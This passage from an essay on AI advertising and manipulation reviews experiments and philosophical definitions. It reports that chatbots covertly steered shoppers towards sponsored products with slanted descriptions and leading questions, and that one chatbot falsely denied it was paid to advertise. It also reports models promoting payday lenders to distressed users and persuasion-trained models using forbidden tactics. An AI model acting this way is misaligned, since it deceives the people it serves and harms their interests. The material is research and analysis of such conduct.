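Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, towards which books. Detection accuracy is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and people who noticed no bias scored zero. Participants also chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar, then chose again after the researchers explained the experiment and identified the sponsored books.

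| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book | Kept it after the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat, placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Chat, persuasion, labelled | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
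| Chat, persuasion, subtle | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Moving from a search page to a chat made little difference. Telling the model to persuade added 34 percentage points, and the five models did not differ significantly from one another. Salvi and colleagues emphasise that persuasion nearly tripled the search page's rate, but the chat with placement alone is the more useful comparison, because placement at the top of the search page did barely better than chance in this experiment.

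The instructions were also unusually blunt. In the two covert versions, they told the model that participants had agreed to be deceived, which may have made it more willing to push them. A shop might give milder instructions, though results from the subtle version suggest these would still work.

The share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with the label and warning. This difference is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval, which runs from a reduction of about 13 points to an increase of about 1, doesn't rule out an effect. The labelled group also took part about two weeks after the unlabelled one, so the groups may have differed in ways that random assignment didn't control for. The data indicate that most of the persuasive effect remains despite the label, since even a 13-point reduction would leave the rate far above the 26.8% for placement alone.

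The experiment may understate how useful the label is, because the researchers asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere. A shopper who sees "Sponsored" on a real website can read reviews on another one, and this may be the most useful thing a label prompts people to do.

### Faint praise for the alternatives

Salvi and colleagues identified eleven techniques in the conversations, six that promote a book and five that criticize one. Three language models coded each description, and a technique counted only if all three agreed. Their results closely matched those of human coders.

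In the persuasion version, superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of the others, and links to the reader's own tastes were 65 points more common. Descriptions of the other books more often contained caveats and warnings (by 55 points) or were so flat that they gave no reason to be interested (by 42 points). Sponsored books also got 67 more words on average.

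The researchers then estimated how each technique related to the final choice, holding the others constant. Participants were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model added caveats to every unsponsored book and to no sponsored one than when it treated the two kinds alike. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions of the unsponsored books and 12 for personalisation. Praise for the sponsored book was not significantly associated with the choice.

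These are associations, because the models' techniques depended on what people wrote. A reader who is hard to please might prompt more caveats and also be easier to push towards whatever book the model recommends confidently. The result for praise is also weaker than it looks, because nearly every sponsored description contained praise, which leaves little to compare it with. The analysis therefore can't show that criticising the alternatives works better than praising the product.

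False claims about sponsored books were rare, only 3 points more common than for the other books. A check like Baidu's, which compares an advertisement with the seller's own page, would miss most of this steering. It would pass both the four warm sentences about the loan and the short one about the interest-free plan, because each is accurate. A checker would have to compare the descriptions with each other to catch the problem.

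The label did not make the models more even-handed. They used almost the same persuasion techniques as before and sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

An assistant can also steer a shopper before it mentions a product. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this with simulated shoppers in 40 cases. After a neutral question, the selecting model chose the sponsored product in 16 cases (40%), which were all the cases where it was the best choice. After a question aimed at that product's strengths, the model chose it in those 16 cases and 12 more (70%), and the shopper was worse off in all 12. No people took part, so the size of the effect on real customers is unknown. In the furniture shop, an assistant could steer a customer towards the loan by asking "How low would you like your monthly payments to be?" or towards the other plan by asking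 "Do you want to avoid interest?" A label on the loan would appear only after the question, so it would not reveal the steering.

### Whether people stood by their choices

People who had talked to a persuading model kept their book instead of taking the dollar about as often as anyone else. The rates ranged from 30% to 39%, with no significant differences between versions. Salvi and colleagues infer that the models genuinely convinced people, because those who had merely given in to pressure would have taken the money.

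This is reasonable, but the test is not very demanding. About two thirds of participants in every version preferred one dollar to a book that sold for about seven, so most people didn't value their choice much, whoever had influenced it. A reader can also easily be content with a book without knowing she would have liked another more.

Learning about the persuasion did change some minds. In each of the three persuasion versions, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points. That was about one in six of those who had kept their book, compared with one in thirteen after using the search page. The share also fell by three points in the chat with placement alone, where the model had not argued for anything. Some people may simply dislike finding out that a chatbot's list had a sponsor.

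If persuasion is wrong only when it leaves people with things they don't want, the similar rates before the explanation are mild evidence that this persuasion was not wrong. The fall afterwards matters more under Christman's historical test, which depends on whether a person would have resisted the process had she paid attention to it. The explanation comes close to testing this directly, and the result suggests that about one in six people would have resisted. The rest may have approved of the process or not cared enough about an e-book to change their minds.

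The rate fell as much in the labelled group as in the others, although people in that group had known from the start that the chatbot would promote some books. They must have learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the label, perhaps how strongly the model had promoted those books.

Satisfaction scores would not have revealed any of this. Participants rated the persuading chatbot as highly as the one that only placed sponsored books first, and both above the search page. They were also about equally confident that their book suited them. Adding such ratings to a model's training objective would therefore do little to reduce steering.

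It is unclear how far these results extend to more important purchases. A bad e-book costs little, and someone borrowing to buy a sofa has more reason to check what she hears. But loan terms are harder to judge than the description of a novel, which might make her rely on the assistant more. The experiment also covered a single session of about eleven minutes, and repeated use could build either trust or suspicion. A real advertiser would promote each book to people likely to want it, rather than at random as in the experiment, which would probably raise sales and leave more buyers with something they liked. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how far a model can influence people's choices than of how often they end up worse off as a result.

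### Advertisements woven into answers

People in the e-book shop knew they were shopping. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025 as *Ads that Talk Back*) studied advertisements placed in answers to ordinary requests. The chatbot inferred a user's interests, age group and personality from the conversation, picked a suitable product and worked it into the reply. The 179 participants used it for tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter, believing the study was about the chatbot's personality. Some saw no advertisements, some saw unlabelled ones, and others saw answers with a small blue "Sponsored" link in the bottom right corner.

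About half of the 58 people who had the link said they had not noticed it, and at most four clicked on it. Most people in the advertising groups noticed brand names, but many took them for ordinary suggestions, and some thought the advertisers' links were references. With GPT-4o, participants rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without advertisements. Adding the label lowered the ratings. Each group had only about 30 people, so these differences are uncertain. The chatbot also advertised at every remotely relevant opportunity, which a company would probably avoid.

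In one case, the chatbot was helping to write a teacher's cover letter and added a sentence about using Canva, a design service, to make classroom materials, which the participant reported as a problem. The identity appeals in the previous section make suggestions to people about who they are, whereas here the chatbot put an advertiser's product into someone's own account of their working life, addressed to a future employer.

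Participants who objected to the advertisements mostly ignored the link and complained to the chatbot. About 18 asked it about the advertising or told it to stop. GPT-4o tended to comply, while GPT-3.5 struggled to. One participant asked whether the chatbot was being paid to advertise, and it answered no. Tang and colleagues suggest building explanations and controls into the conversation. This fits how participants behaved, but it would help only if the chatbot answered questions about advertising truthfully.

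### A disclosure that did reduce persuasion

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) found a disclosure that had a large effect. In July 2026, 1,500 adults in Britain talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 government policies. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw that label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, the method it would use and the order to hide its goal.

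Without disclosure, the conversation moved people 12.6 points towards the policy on a 100-point scale. With the AI label it moved them 13.1 points, so the label did not reduce the shift. This is unsurprising, because at least 98% of participants in every group recognised that they were talking to an AI. They did not know the chatbot's instructions, and showing them these cut the shift to 6.3 points. People who had read the instructions also mentally argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative.

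One possible reason this worked so much better than the warning in the e-book shop is that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people exactly what the chatbot would try to do and how, whereas the shop's warning said only that its chatbot would promote some products. A general warning also seems to have failed in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment with 2,610 people. One of its labels cautioned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

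The subject may also matter. People can draw on their own views about government policy to argue back, but someone choosing between two unfamiliar novels has little to go on except the descriptions, even if she knows they are slanted. Part of the disclosure's effect may come from revealing the order to hide the goal, which looks bad in itself. If a seller's chatbot had no such order, the disclosure would be less alarming and perhaps less effective.

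### What disclosure is for

Whether labels work depends on what they are meant to achieve. The least ambitious aim is to tell people that somebody has paid. A small link often fails to do even this. About half of the people in Tang and colleagues' study missed it. The more prominent label in the e-book shop roughly doubled detection accuracy, to 35.1%. That figure may understate what people knew, because they were asked about "bias" and might not use that word for an openly labelled promotion. But they evidently did not connect the label with the way the chatbot described the other books.

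A label may also help people to resist. Here the commercial evidence is discouraging, and the political experiment shows that a more specific disclosure can do better. Resistance is not always the right goal, however. If a labelled advertisement persuades someone by giving her good reasons, nothing has gone wrong. The failure in the e-book shop was that people kept favouring books which, on average, were no better for them. (That they did so despite the label also bears on whether manipulation has to be hidden, which the next section takes up.)

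Companies sometimes treat a label as a way of obtaining consent, reasoning that anyone who keeps using the service after seeing it has accepted the advertising. None of these studies tested consent directly, but they give reasons for doubt. People cannot agree to advertising they have not noticed. Those who told the chatbot to stop were refusing, whatever the link said, and some of the people who had seen the labels in the e-book shop still gave up their book once they knew more. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports a survey of only 48 people, in which 64.6% found advertisements in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4.2% found them acceptable. Most expected such advertisements within a year anyway, so continued use may show resignation more than agreement. A setting that lets people turn the advertising off without penalty would give better evidence of what they accept.

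The strongest argument for labels is that they help assign responsibility, which depends less on whether customers read them. When a company marks a product as sponsored, a regulator can check that statement, and leaving the label off breaks a clear rule. The wording affects what the public holds a company responsible for. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who had seen the instructions supported stronger penalties for the campaign, while the AI label had no such effect. "Sponsored" discloses the payment but not what the company told the model to do in return. Labels could also shift responsibility onto customers if companies answer every complaint by saying the customer had been warned.

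### Separating recommendation from promotion

Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels are necessary but far from sufficient, and suggest requiring companies to keep recommendations separate from commercial aims. Under this requirement, the model that answers the question would have no information about who had paid, and any advertisement would appear separately beside the answer.

Their own experiment gives some support for this. In the chat with placement alone, the model was instructed to ignore sponsorship and described sponsored and unsponsored books in nearly the same language. People in that chat chose a sponsored book 26.8% of the time, compared with 55.5% when the model tried to persuade them and labels were shown. Instructing the model to ignore sponsorship reduced the choice of sponsored books far more than labels did.

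The large platforms already follow something like this arrangement. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reviewed their official documents and found that they mostly describe clearly labelled, visually distinct advertisements. In ChatGPT, these may appear below the answers for users on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan. *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, from the advertising industry body NAI, likewise describes the advertisements as outside the main response. OpenAI promises that advertisements do not affect the answers, and a later section considers the value of such a promise.

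Separation has to cover the assistant's questions as well as its answers, or the assistant can steer customers through its questions instead. Separation does not apply to a sponsored agent, whose whole purpose is promotion. Such an agent may be acceptable if the customer chose to talk to a seller and always knows that she is doing so. A shop's own assistant is harder to classify, because every product it recommends earns the shop money, but some earn more than others.

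Outsiders can't see whether a company has kept the two apart, but they may be able to test it. Assigning sponsorship at random made the steering measurable in the e-book shop, and an auditor with access to the system could use the same method. She would mark the loan as sponsored in half of a set of test conversations and the interest-free plan in the other half, then compare the descriptions. If the caveats about each product change depending on which one is sponsored, the recommendation is not independent.

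Customers can do something similar for themselves by first asking for a neutral comparison table. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, gave models instructions that favoured sponsored airlines, then had a simulated customer ask for a flight. One option was sponsored and cost about twice as much as the other. Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. When the customer asked for the table first, the rate fell to 1.0%. For two older OpenAI models, it fell from 53% to zero. A table probably helps because it lists the same facts about each option, which leaves the model less room to describe the cheaper one flatly.

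But a customer has to suspect a problem before she asks for a comparison table, and the table only helps if it includes a better option. In another test, Maier and colleagues instructed models to promote payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans, and had a user describe being in financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted such a lender in all 200 conversations, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. A table comparing three payday lenders would have helped that user choose among them, but the best advice may have been not to borrow from any of them.

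## What makes an influence manipulative

In the labelled version of the e-book shop, people knew the chatbot would promote some of the books, and more than half still chose a promoted one. If manipulation has to be hidden, the label may have made the chatbot's influence more acceptable. But if manipulation means giving people bad reasons, or not caring what reasons they have, the label changed very little. The earlier working definition cannot settle which view is right, because it mostly lists what manipulation is not.

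Philosophers have offered more exact definitions. Robert Noggle, who has defended one of the best known, surveys them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026). He separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. It also helps to ask separately who is to blame. The definitions are meant to answer only the first question, and whether an advertisement is manipulative does not determine how wrong it is.

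### Getting around reason

Many people would say that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest example if it worked as people imagine, because it would create a desire without giving the person anything to think about.

Real influences rarely bypass reasoning so completely. The lonely man who reads that friends come where there is room to sit may still compare three sofas, check the monthly payment and decide that company is worth the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten everyday tactics, including guilt trips, nagging and exaggeration, and none of them completely stops the victim from deliberating.

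A looser version that counts every influence that is not strictly rational is too broad. Someone who wears a good suit to an interview gives the employer almost no evidence of what he is like on other days, but it would be odd to accuse him of manipulation. Gruesome pictures on cigarette packets may give smokers no new information, yet most people accept them. Klenk adds that we believe much of what credible people tell us without thinking it through, and they are not manipulating us either.

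Moti Gorin objects that manipulators can work through reason. In his view, manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Suppose a salesman truthfully tells a mother that a sofa's fabric is easy to clean. He doesn't care whether this matters to her, has noticed that parents buy when they hear it, and would have said anything else that worked as well. On Gorin's account, he is manipulating her even if she thinks clearly about the fabric.

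Massimo Renzo (2025) goes further and argues that the manipulator needs the victim's reasoning and turns it against her. This fits the shopping assistant that gives four warm sentences to a loan and one flat sentence to the interest-free plan. The customer compares the two sensibly, but the descriptions she relies on favor the loan. Accounts like Renzo's still need a standard for which reasons count. The Muslim customer's rule against interest is a reason for her because she accepts it. But someone who thinks the rule is mistaken might say that a message that made her forget it had brought her closer to the reasons she really has.

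### Trickery

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares the manipulator to someone adjusting three psychological levers in another person: belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting. A belief should be true, and the person should attend to it when it is relevant to her decision. A desire should fit what she thinks she has reason to do. An emotion should suit the facts and draw her attention to what matters. Manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting.

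This covers much more than lying. In one of Noggle's cases, an advertiser makes no false statement but creates the impression that a car will give its owner youth, vigour and sex appeal. In another, Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that she may lose her job, to make her anxious and therefore easier to bully. Her worry is justified and the reminder is true, but it has nothing to do with the holidays. The line about friends works on the lonely man in much the same way. His loneliness is real but has little bearing on whether he can afford the loan.

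Reasonable people disagree about which facts are relevant and which emotions fit, so Noggle used the influencer's own opinion as the standard. Just as a liar says what she believes to be false, a manipulator tries to lead someone into a state that she herself considers worse. Noggle also thought it pointless to forbid manipulation if people could not tell when they were doing it.

The philosopher Gillian Brock put to Noggle the case of an advertiser who uses non-rational persuasion and sincerely believes in it. Noggle accepts that this advertiser does not manipulate, just as someone who honestly preaches that the earth is flat does not lie. On his view, if the furniture shop's manager believes that a bigger sofa cures loneliness, the line about friends is not manipulative, although it may be wrong for another reason. That is hard to believe, because the line has the same effect on the man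 either way. Some philosophers avoid this result by asking whether the belief or emotion is in fact faulty, whatever the influencer thinks, but then they have to say which emotions are appropriate, which is the problem Noggle was trying to avoid.

### Pressure

Nagging, sulking and peer pressure are standard examples of manipulation, but they need not involve deception. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times deceives nobody. These tactics make refusal unpleasant, so some writers describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) gave the example of a doctor who makes clear that a patient will upset him by refusing a drug. The patient is not convinced that he needs the drug and could refuse it, but that would be awkward, so he takes it to stay on good terms.

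Repeated notifications fit this description, and so does the "roach motel", a subscription that is much harder to cancel than to start. But some manipulation involves no pressure. In Shakespeare's play, Iago leaves a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspect his wife, and he does this without pressuring Othello. Most authors who write about pressure claim only that it is one way to manipulate.

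Some pressure is not manipulative. A real sale that ends on Sunday puts pressure on a buyer, but telling her about it helps her. Joel Rudinow dealt with such cases in 1978 by counting pressure as manipulative only when the influencer aims it at a supposed weakness in the other person.

Noggle later tried to unite the two ideas. According to *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, manipulative pressure works only if the person acts *akratically*, meaning against her own better judgement. The parent who buys the phone for a quiet evening acts this way. Believing something false and giving in against one's judgement are both mistakes, so Noggle, in *Manipulation* (2025), defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake. But the patient may not be making a mistake. If the doctor really would put less effort into his care after a refusal, taking the drug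 could be the sensible choice.

### Hidden influence

The most influential definition in debates about technology comes from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018). *Online Manipulation* defines manipulation as hidden influence, the covert subversion of another person's power to decide. An influence is hidden if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Their later paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), adds that online manipulation targets and exploits weak points in how people make decisions.

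*Online Manipulation* uses the example of a report by journalists that Facebook let advertisers reach teenagers when they felt "worthless". A girl who sees a make-up advertisement at such a moment knows it is an advertisement but doesn't know why it appeared just then, so she has no reason to be on her guard. Her not knowing this explains fairly well why the practice is troubling, and a definition of manipulation based on pressure would miss it.

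However, plenty of manipulation is open. Klenk repeats Anne Barnhill's example of an estate agent who bakes cookies before a viewing so that the house smells like a home. The buyers may know exactly what the agent is doing and still feel at home. *Manipulation* (Stahl, 2023) describes a similar case from advertising, in which a marketing study found that American women feel least attractive on Mondays and recommended timing beauty advertisements accordingly. Stahl suggests that if consumers understood how companies use such data, they could consciously accept or refuse the influence, and the ethical problem would go away. But a woman who has read the study may still feel unattractive on Monday, and the advertisement may still work on her.

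The labelled e-book shop is a harder case. Most people apparently missed how the chatbot favoured some books, so Susser and colleagues could say that the influence was still hidden in the relevant sense. This is a fair reply, but it means that anyone applying the definition must first decide how much a person has to know. In the British experiment on political persuasion, people who had read the chatbot's full instructions still changed their views about half as much as those who had read nothing. If the chatbot's arguments were bad, it seems strange to say that the same words manipulated people who hadn't read the instructions but merely influenced those who had.

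Klenk also objects on moral grounds. If exposing an influence stops it from being manipulative, the obvious remedy is to train people to spot it, which puts the burden on the victims.

### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk defines an influence as manipulative if it aims at some effect and a wish to show the person good reasons does not explain why the influencer chose that method. Klenk first called this "carelessness" but now prefers "indifference", because a manipulator may plan carefully and be indifferent only to whether the other person ends up with good reasons. For example, a fraudster who writes to a mother pretending to be her child in distress would use another story, or even the truth, if it brought in more money.

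Klenk allows an aim to be a function rather than a thought. The function of a "watch next" button, for example, is to keep people watching, whatever its designers hope. We can therefore apply the definition to software without claiming that software has a mind.

Klenk's account fits a model trained only on response almost exactly. AdLlama's objective, for instance, did not favor a line that offers the buyer a reason, such as one about oak frames, over an equally popular line about loneliness. Klenk's example is A/B testing software that automatically installs the winning design. The site's owner wants more sales and may never notice that the design is a roach motel, which is easy to get into and hard to leave. On Noggle's 1996 account, this is not manipulation because nobody meant to lead customers astray, but Klenk thinks the owner may still have manipulated them.

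However, the definition can also cover honest advertisements produced by the same training. Suppose the system shows a plain table of loan costs because tables increase sales. The wish to give reasons does not explain that choice either, so the table is strictly manipulative under the definition. Klenk acknowledges the risk that all generative systems will count as manipulative, which would make the word useless for telling good uses from bad.

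Klenk suggests testing for indifference by asking what a system that did aim to reveal reasons would have shown the same person. Such a system might well have shown the loan table, and very likely would not have told a lonely man that friends come where there is room to sit. This test gives sensible results, but it shifts attention from why the system chose a message to what the message contains. The shift may be an improvement, since an outsider can compare two messages without access to training data. The test still needs an account of what revealing reasons involves, which Klenk admits is unfinished.

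Someone who thinks manipulation requires intention would answer that we call people careless because they could have taken care, which a falling roof tile could not. On this view, calling a persuasion system indifferent is shorthand for saying that the people who set its objective were indifferent.

### Software that nobody told to manipulate

Even among humans, manipulation may not require a plan. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to try to get someone to do something while being reckless about the means. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and it is plausible that this is their purpose and that Joan has never consciously intended it.

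The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several views on whether software can manipulate people. One is that manipulation never requires intention. Another is that it always does, so these systems do not manipulate. Sven Nyholm takes a middle position and speaks of "manipulation-like" influence. A further view is that the fault lies with the designers, and that a system is manipulative when they did not take enough care to prevent such behaviour.

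*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) divides manipulation into incentives, intent, covertness and harm, which researchers could try to measure separately.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. Carroll and colleagues suggest checking for this by drawing a diagram with arrows from the system's action, through whatever the action affects, to the reward. If a route passes through a person's state of mind, there is an incentive to change it. In the sofa example, the wording affects how the man feels about another evening alone, the feeling affects whether he clicks, and the click is the reward. The diagram doesn't show whether the system has learned to use this route, since it may have had too little data. Rewarding a system over months adds more routes, because it could then gain by changing a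 customer's habits, which no single advertisement can do. A model can also pick up manipulative phrases by imitating human writing, without any such incentive.

A system has *intent*, in their sense, if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects its objective. This implies nothing about consciousness. One test they review, by Hal Ashton, is modelled on criminal law. It requires that the system had alternatives, can observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefits from it. By this test, an advertising system that picks the wording with the highest predicted click rate seems to intend the click. It much less clearly intends to exploit loneliness, because it records clicks but not how anyone felt. Chatbots that reason in words may come closer, as some of the Old Bailey prosecutor models did when they named forbidden tactics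 and then used them.

Leaving intent out of the definition of manipulation also causes a problem. Software that tries out wordings at random will sometimes produce a cruel one, show it to two hundred people and drop it. Carroll and colleagues think it is too strict to call such an accident manipulation. Their objection doesn't apply if the software keeps the wording because it sells.

*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They argue that a person who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. This argument is the least convincing part of the paper. A nagged parent knows about the influence and doesn't assent to it, but can still say no, and the paper elsewhere describes coercion as leaving a person only one acceptable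 option.

*Harm* means that the person would have been better off without the influence, so judging it depends on what would have happened instead. The man might have bought no sofa, saved up and paid cash, or seen a competitor's worse offer. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can choose between these alternatives without making a value judgement. They also note that some influences that look manipulative benefit people.

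They do not combine the four parts into a definition, but this may not matter much in practice. An engineer can examine a system's incentives from its training set-up alone, and can remove an incentive to exploit loneliness without an agreed definition of manipulation.

### The accounts applied to four advertisements

Suppose the furniture shop runs four messages:

- **The offer.** A man who has searched for a sofa sees "Oak sofa, £900, or twelve payments of £75 with no interest". All of it is true.
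- **The false shortage.** The advertisement says "Only two left at this price", and the manager knows that there are two hundred in the warehouse.
- **The full room.** A woman who values hospitality sees the sofa surrounded by guests, with the line "For people whose door is always open". A label tells her that the message is sponsored and that software chose it from her activity.
- **The quiet slight.** The shopping assistant praises the loan and mentions the interest-free plan flatly, without saying anything false.

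The table uses the strict version of the bypassing account and Noggle's 1996 version of the trickery account.

| Message | Bypasses reason | Trickery | Pressure | Hidden influence | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The offer | No | No | No | No | Yes by the letter, no by the comparison with an honest system |
| The false shortage | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The full room | No | Only if the seller thinks the feeling is misplaced | No | Mostly no | Yes, if the system chose it only because it sells |
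| The quiet slight | No | Yes, if somebody intended the slant | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the two readings of Klenk's account differ on the offer. Nearly everyone would call the offer honest, which is a good reason to prefer the comparison with an honest system.

The false shortage is intuitively the clearest case of manipulation, but the bypassing account wrongly excludes it because the buyer reasons correctly from false information. If only two are left and she wants one, waiting is risky. The trickery and pressure accounts both count the false shortage as manipulative, but for different reasons. If there really were two left, Noggle's trickery account would not count the message as manipulative, while a simple pressure account still would, because the message hurries her. The influence counts as hidden because she cannot easily discover that the claim is false, even though she can see that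 the shop wants her to hurry. If a language model had made up the number without anyone at the shop noticing, Noggle's account would no longer apply, though the claim would be just as false.

Whether the picture of the full room tricks her depends on what the manager believes. If he thinks the sofa will help her to have people round, he is appealing to a feeling that fits the purchase. But if he knows from his own customers that new sofas bring no new guests, he is misleading her. The label discloses most of what could be hidden, but not that the advertisement may change how she sees herself, as the advertisement for the green speaker did. On Klenk's account, choosing the picture only because it sells to people like her would be manipulative. Yet an honest system might also have shown guests, since the number of people a sofa seats matters to someone who entertains. The message may therefore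 be harmless even if the system chose it carelessly.

The quiet slight puts no pressure on anyone, and the customer uses her reason throughout. It counts as hidden because she would have to compare the two descriptions side by side to notice the difference. On Noggle's account, it is manipulative if the lender told the assistant to play down the alternative, because deliberately leaving out relevant facts is one of his forms of trickery. If the assistant learned the habit from sales data, nobody intended it, so it isn't manipulative on his account, even though the customer reads the same sentences. This result gives a company a reason not to look at what its software has learned. Noggle could reply that deliberate ignorance is a serious wrong of its own, but it would still be strange to call only one of two identical conversations manipulative.

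### Whether one definition is needed

One could cover what each definition misses by combining them and calling an influence manipulative if it bypasses reason, tricks people or pressures them. Klenk objects that this combined definition wrongly counts every influence that any of its parts wrongly counts. It also obscures that different problems need different remedies. A disclaimer may help against hidden influence, but it does nothing about nagging.

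Klenk also points out that the sentence "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or a fair complaint, and the words do not show which. A software filter that looks for manipulative wording therefore could not tell the two apart. A second model that penalises forbidden tactics, like the one the engineers used to train the Old Bailey prosecutors, has the same limitation. It can catch an invented fact if it has the evidence, but it cannot tell from the text alone whether the line about guests went to a woman planning a party or to a man whom nobody visits.

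Shlomo Cohen (2025) doubts that manipulation has a strict definition. In his view, to see an influence as manipulation is to see it as operating a person like a mechanism. This image fits a case better the more it has of certain features, including exploiting psychological weaknesses, getting inside the person's head, lack of transparency and unwanted effects. By this count, the line about friends is a fairly clear case and the full room a marginal one, which is probably close to how most people would judge them. But a platform deciding whether to block an advertisement would still need a cutoff.

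Cass Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025), which covers algorithms and generative AI as well as everyday influence, proposes a legal right against manipulation, though Sunstein is sceptical that a precise definition can capture the ordinary concept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein holds that an approximate definition is enough for this purpose if it picks out the forms that governments should regulate. That seems right for the false shortage, which a rule can describe without settling any of the disputes above, but an approximate definition is less help with the full room.

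### Appeals to emotion and belonging

None of the more plausible accounts treats emotional appeals as manipulative in themselves. Noggle imagines someone who describes starving children in vivid detail so that the listener will give their suffering its proper weight. He thinks this is not manipulative, even though the method is not purely rational. The same method becomes manipulative when the speaker uses it to make a feeling stronger than the facts deserve, or to bring it into a decision where it is irrelevant. For example, an advertisement's picture of a child asleep in a safe car seat appeals to a parent's fear, which is relevant if the seat really protects better than a cheaper one. If both seats had the same results in the same tests, the picture leads the parent to pay more for no extra protection.

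Appeals to belonging work similarly. "Many families from your mosque chose the interest-free plan" may be useful to a customer who wants to know how others follow the rule against interest, provided it is true and she doesn't mind the shop knowing which mosque she attends. "Don't be the only family on the street without one" gives her no reason to buy except to avoid embarrassment. This is mild peer pressure, which most people consider manipulative even when nobody hides it.

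A purchase that seems foolish is not enough to show that the buyer was manipulated. Sarah Skwire criticised the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller for being too quick to see manipulation in the choices of people poorer than themselves. A family that spends a month's wages on a sofa for guests may care more about hospitality than the person judging them does. Evidence of manipulation has to come from how the seller influenced the buyer.

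### Whether it is wrong, and who is to blame

Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong, all things considered. The standard counterexample is an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. A common view is that manipulation is wrong unless something defeats or outweighs the objection to it. Misdirection in a card game isn't wrong at all, whereas manipulating a friend to keep her from returning to a violent partner may be justified but still worse than persuading her openly. Wanting to sell more sofas does not give a shop a comparable justification for manipulating its customers.

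Authors disagree more about why manipulation is wrong. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) offers two explanations. The Kantian one is that manipulation insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The welfare one is that manipulation puts an outsider's choice in place of the choice of the person who has to live with the result, and who usually knows more about her own life. The welfare argument applies well to advertising, although a platform may have data on habits that a customer has never noticed in herself. It still lacks much of what she knows, such as whether she intends to keep a religious rule.

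The argument from autonomy is common but contested. Klenk and Hancock argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019) that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so critics of online manipulation need evidence that it reduces autonomy and cannot assume this by definition. Sophie Gibert (2023) denies that manipulation is wrong in itself. She thinks wrongful cases infringe some other right, as the false shortage presumably infringes a right not to be lied to. The line about friends looks at least as objectionable, but the right it infringes is harder to name.

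Cohen also rejects the presumption against manipulation. He counts much ordinary tact, such as putting a nervous guest at ease, as manipulative, and concludes that manipulation is often bad but not inherently so. He and Noggle argue about this in *Manipulation: A Debate*, which De Marco and Davies edited for the *Journal of Practical Ethics* (2026). Their disagreement is partly about how widely to use the word, and it matters less for advertising than it may seem. A host who calms a guest usually wants what the guest wants, but a seller's interest coincides with the buyer's only some of the time. A system that maximises sales does not distinguish those times from the rest.

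Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of a relationship. This explains why the same slanted praise seems worse from some sources than from others. A customer in a furniture shop expects the salesman to favour his own sofas. If she asks a general assistant that has helped her with her tax return and her daughter's homework, she reasonably expects impartial advice, and slanted praise takes advantage of that expectation.

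Blame is a separate problem, because the shop's manager and the platform's engineers both contribute and neither may have meant any harm. Carroll and colleagues insist that attributing intent to a system does not excuse its designers, who remain responsible for its safety however unpredictable it becomes. This is easiest to accept when the result was foreseeable. Engineers who reward a system for getting responses, but not for honesty, can expect it to find some dishonest ways of getting them, as the experiments on persuasion training show. The manager of a small shop may have no way of knowing which line the platform showed to whom, and is hardly to blame for one she never saw. But she can no longer plead ignorance if a customer's daughter writes to tell her which line her father was shown and she leaves the campaign running because it sells.

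## Whether a system that maximises sales can respect a cultural commitment

A furniture shop's customer who dislikes grey sofas may still buy one at half price. A Muslim customer who turns down the shop's loan at 9% because her religion forbids interest has no more reason to accept it at 4%, since she would still be paying interest. The shop's software records the same refusal from both customers, but a lower price gives only the first a reason to reconsider.

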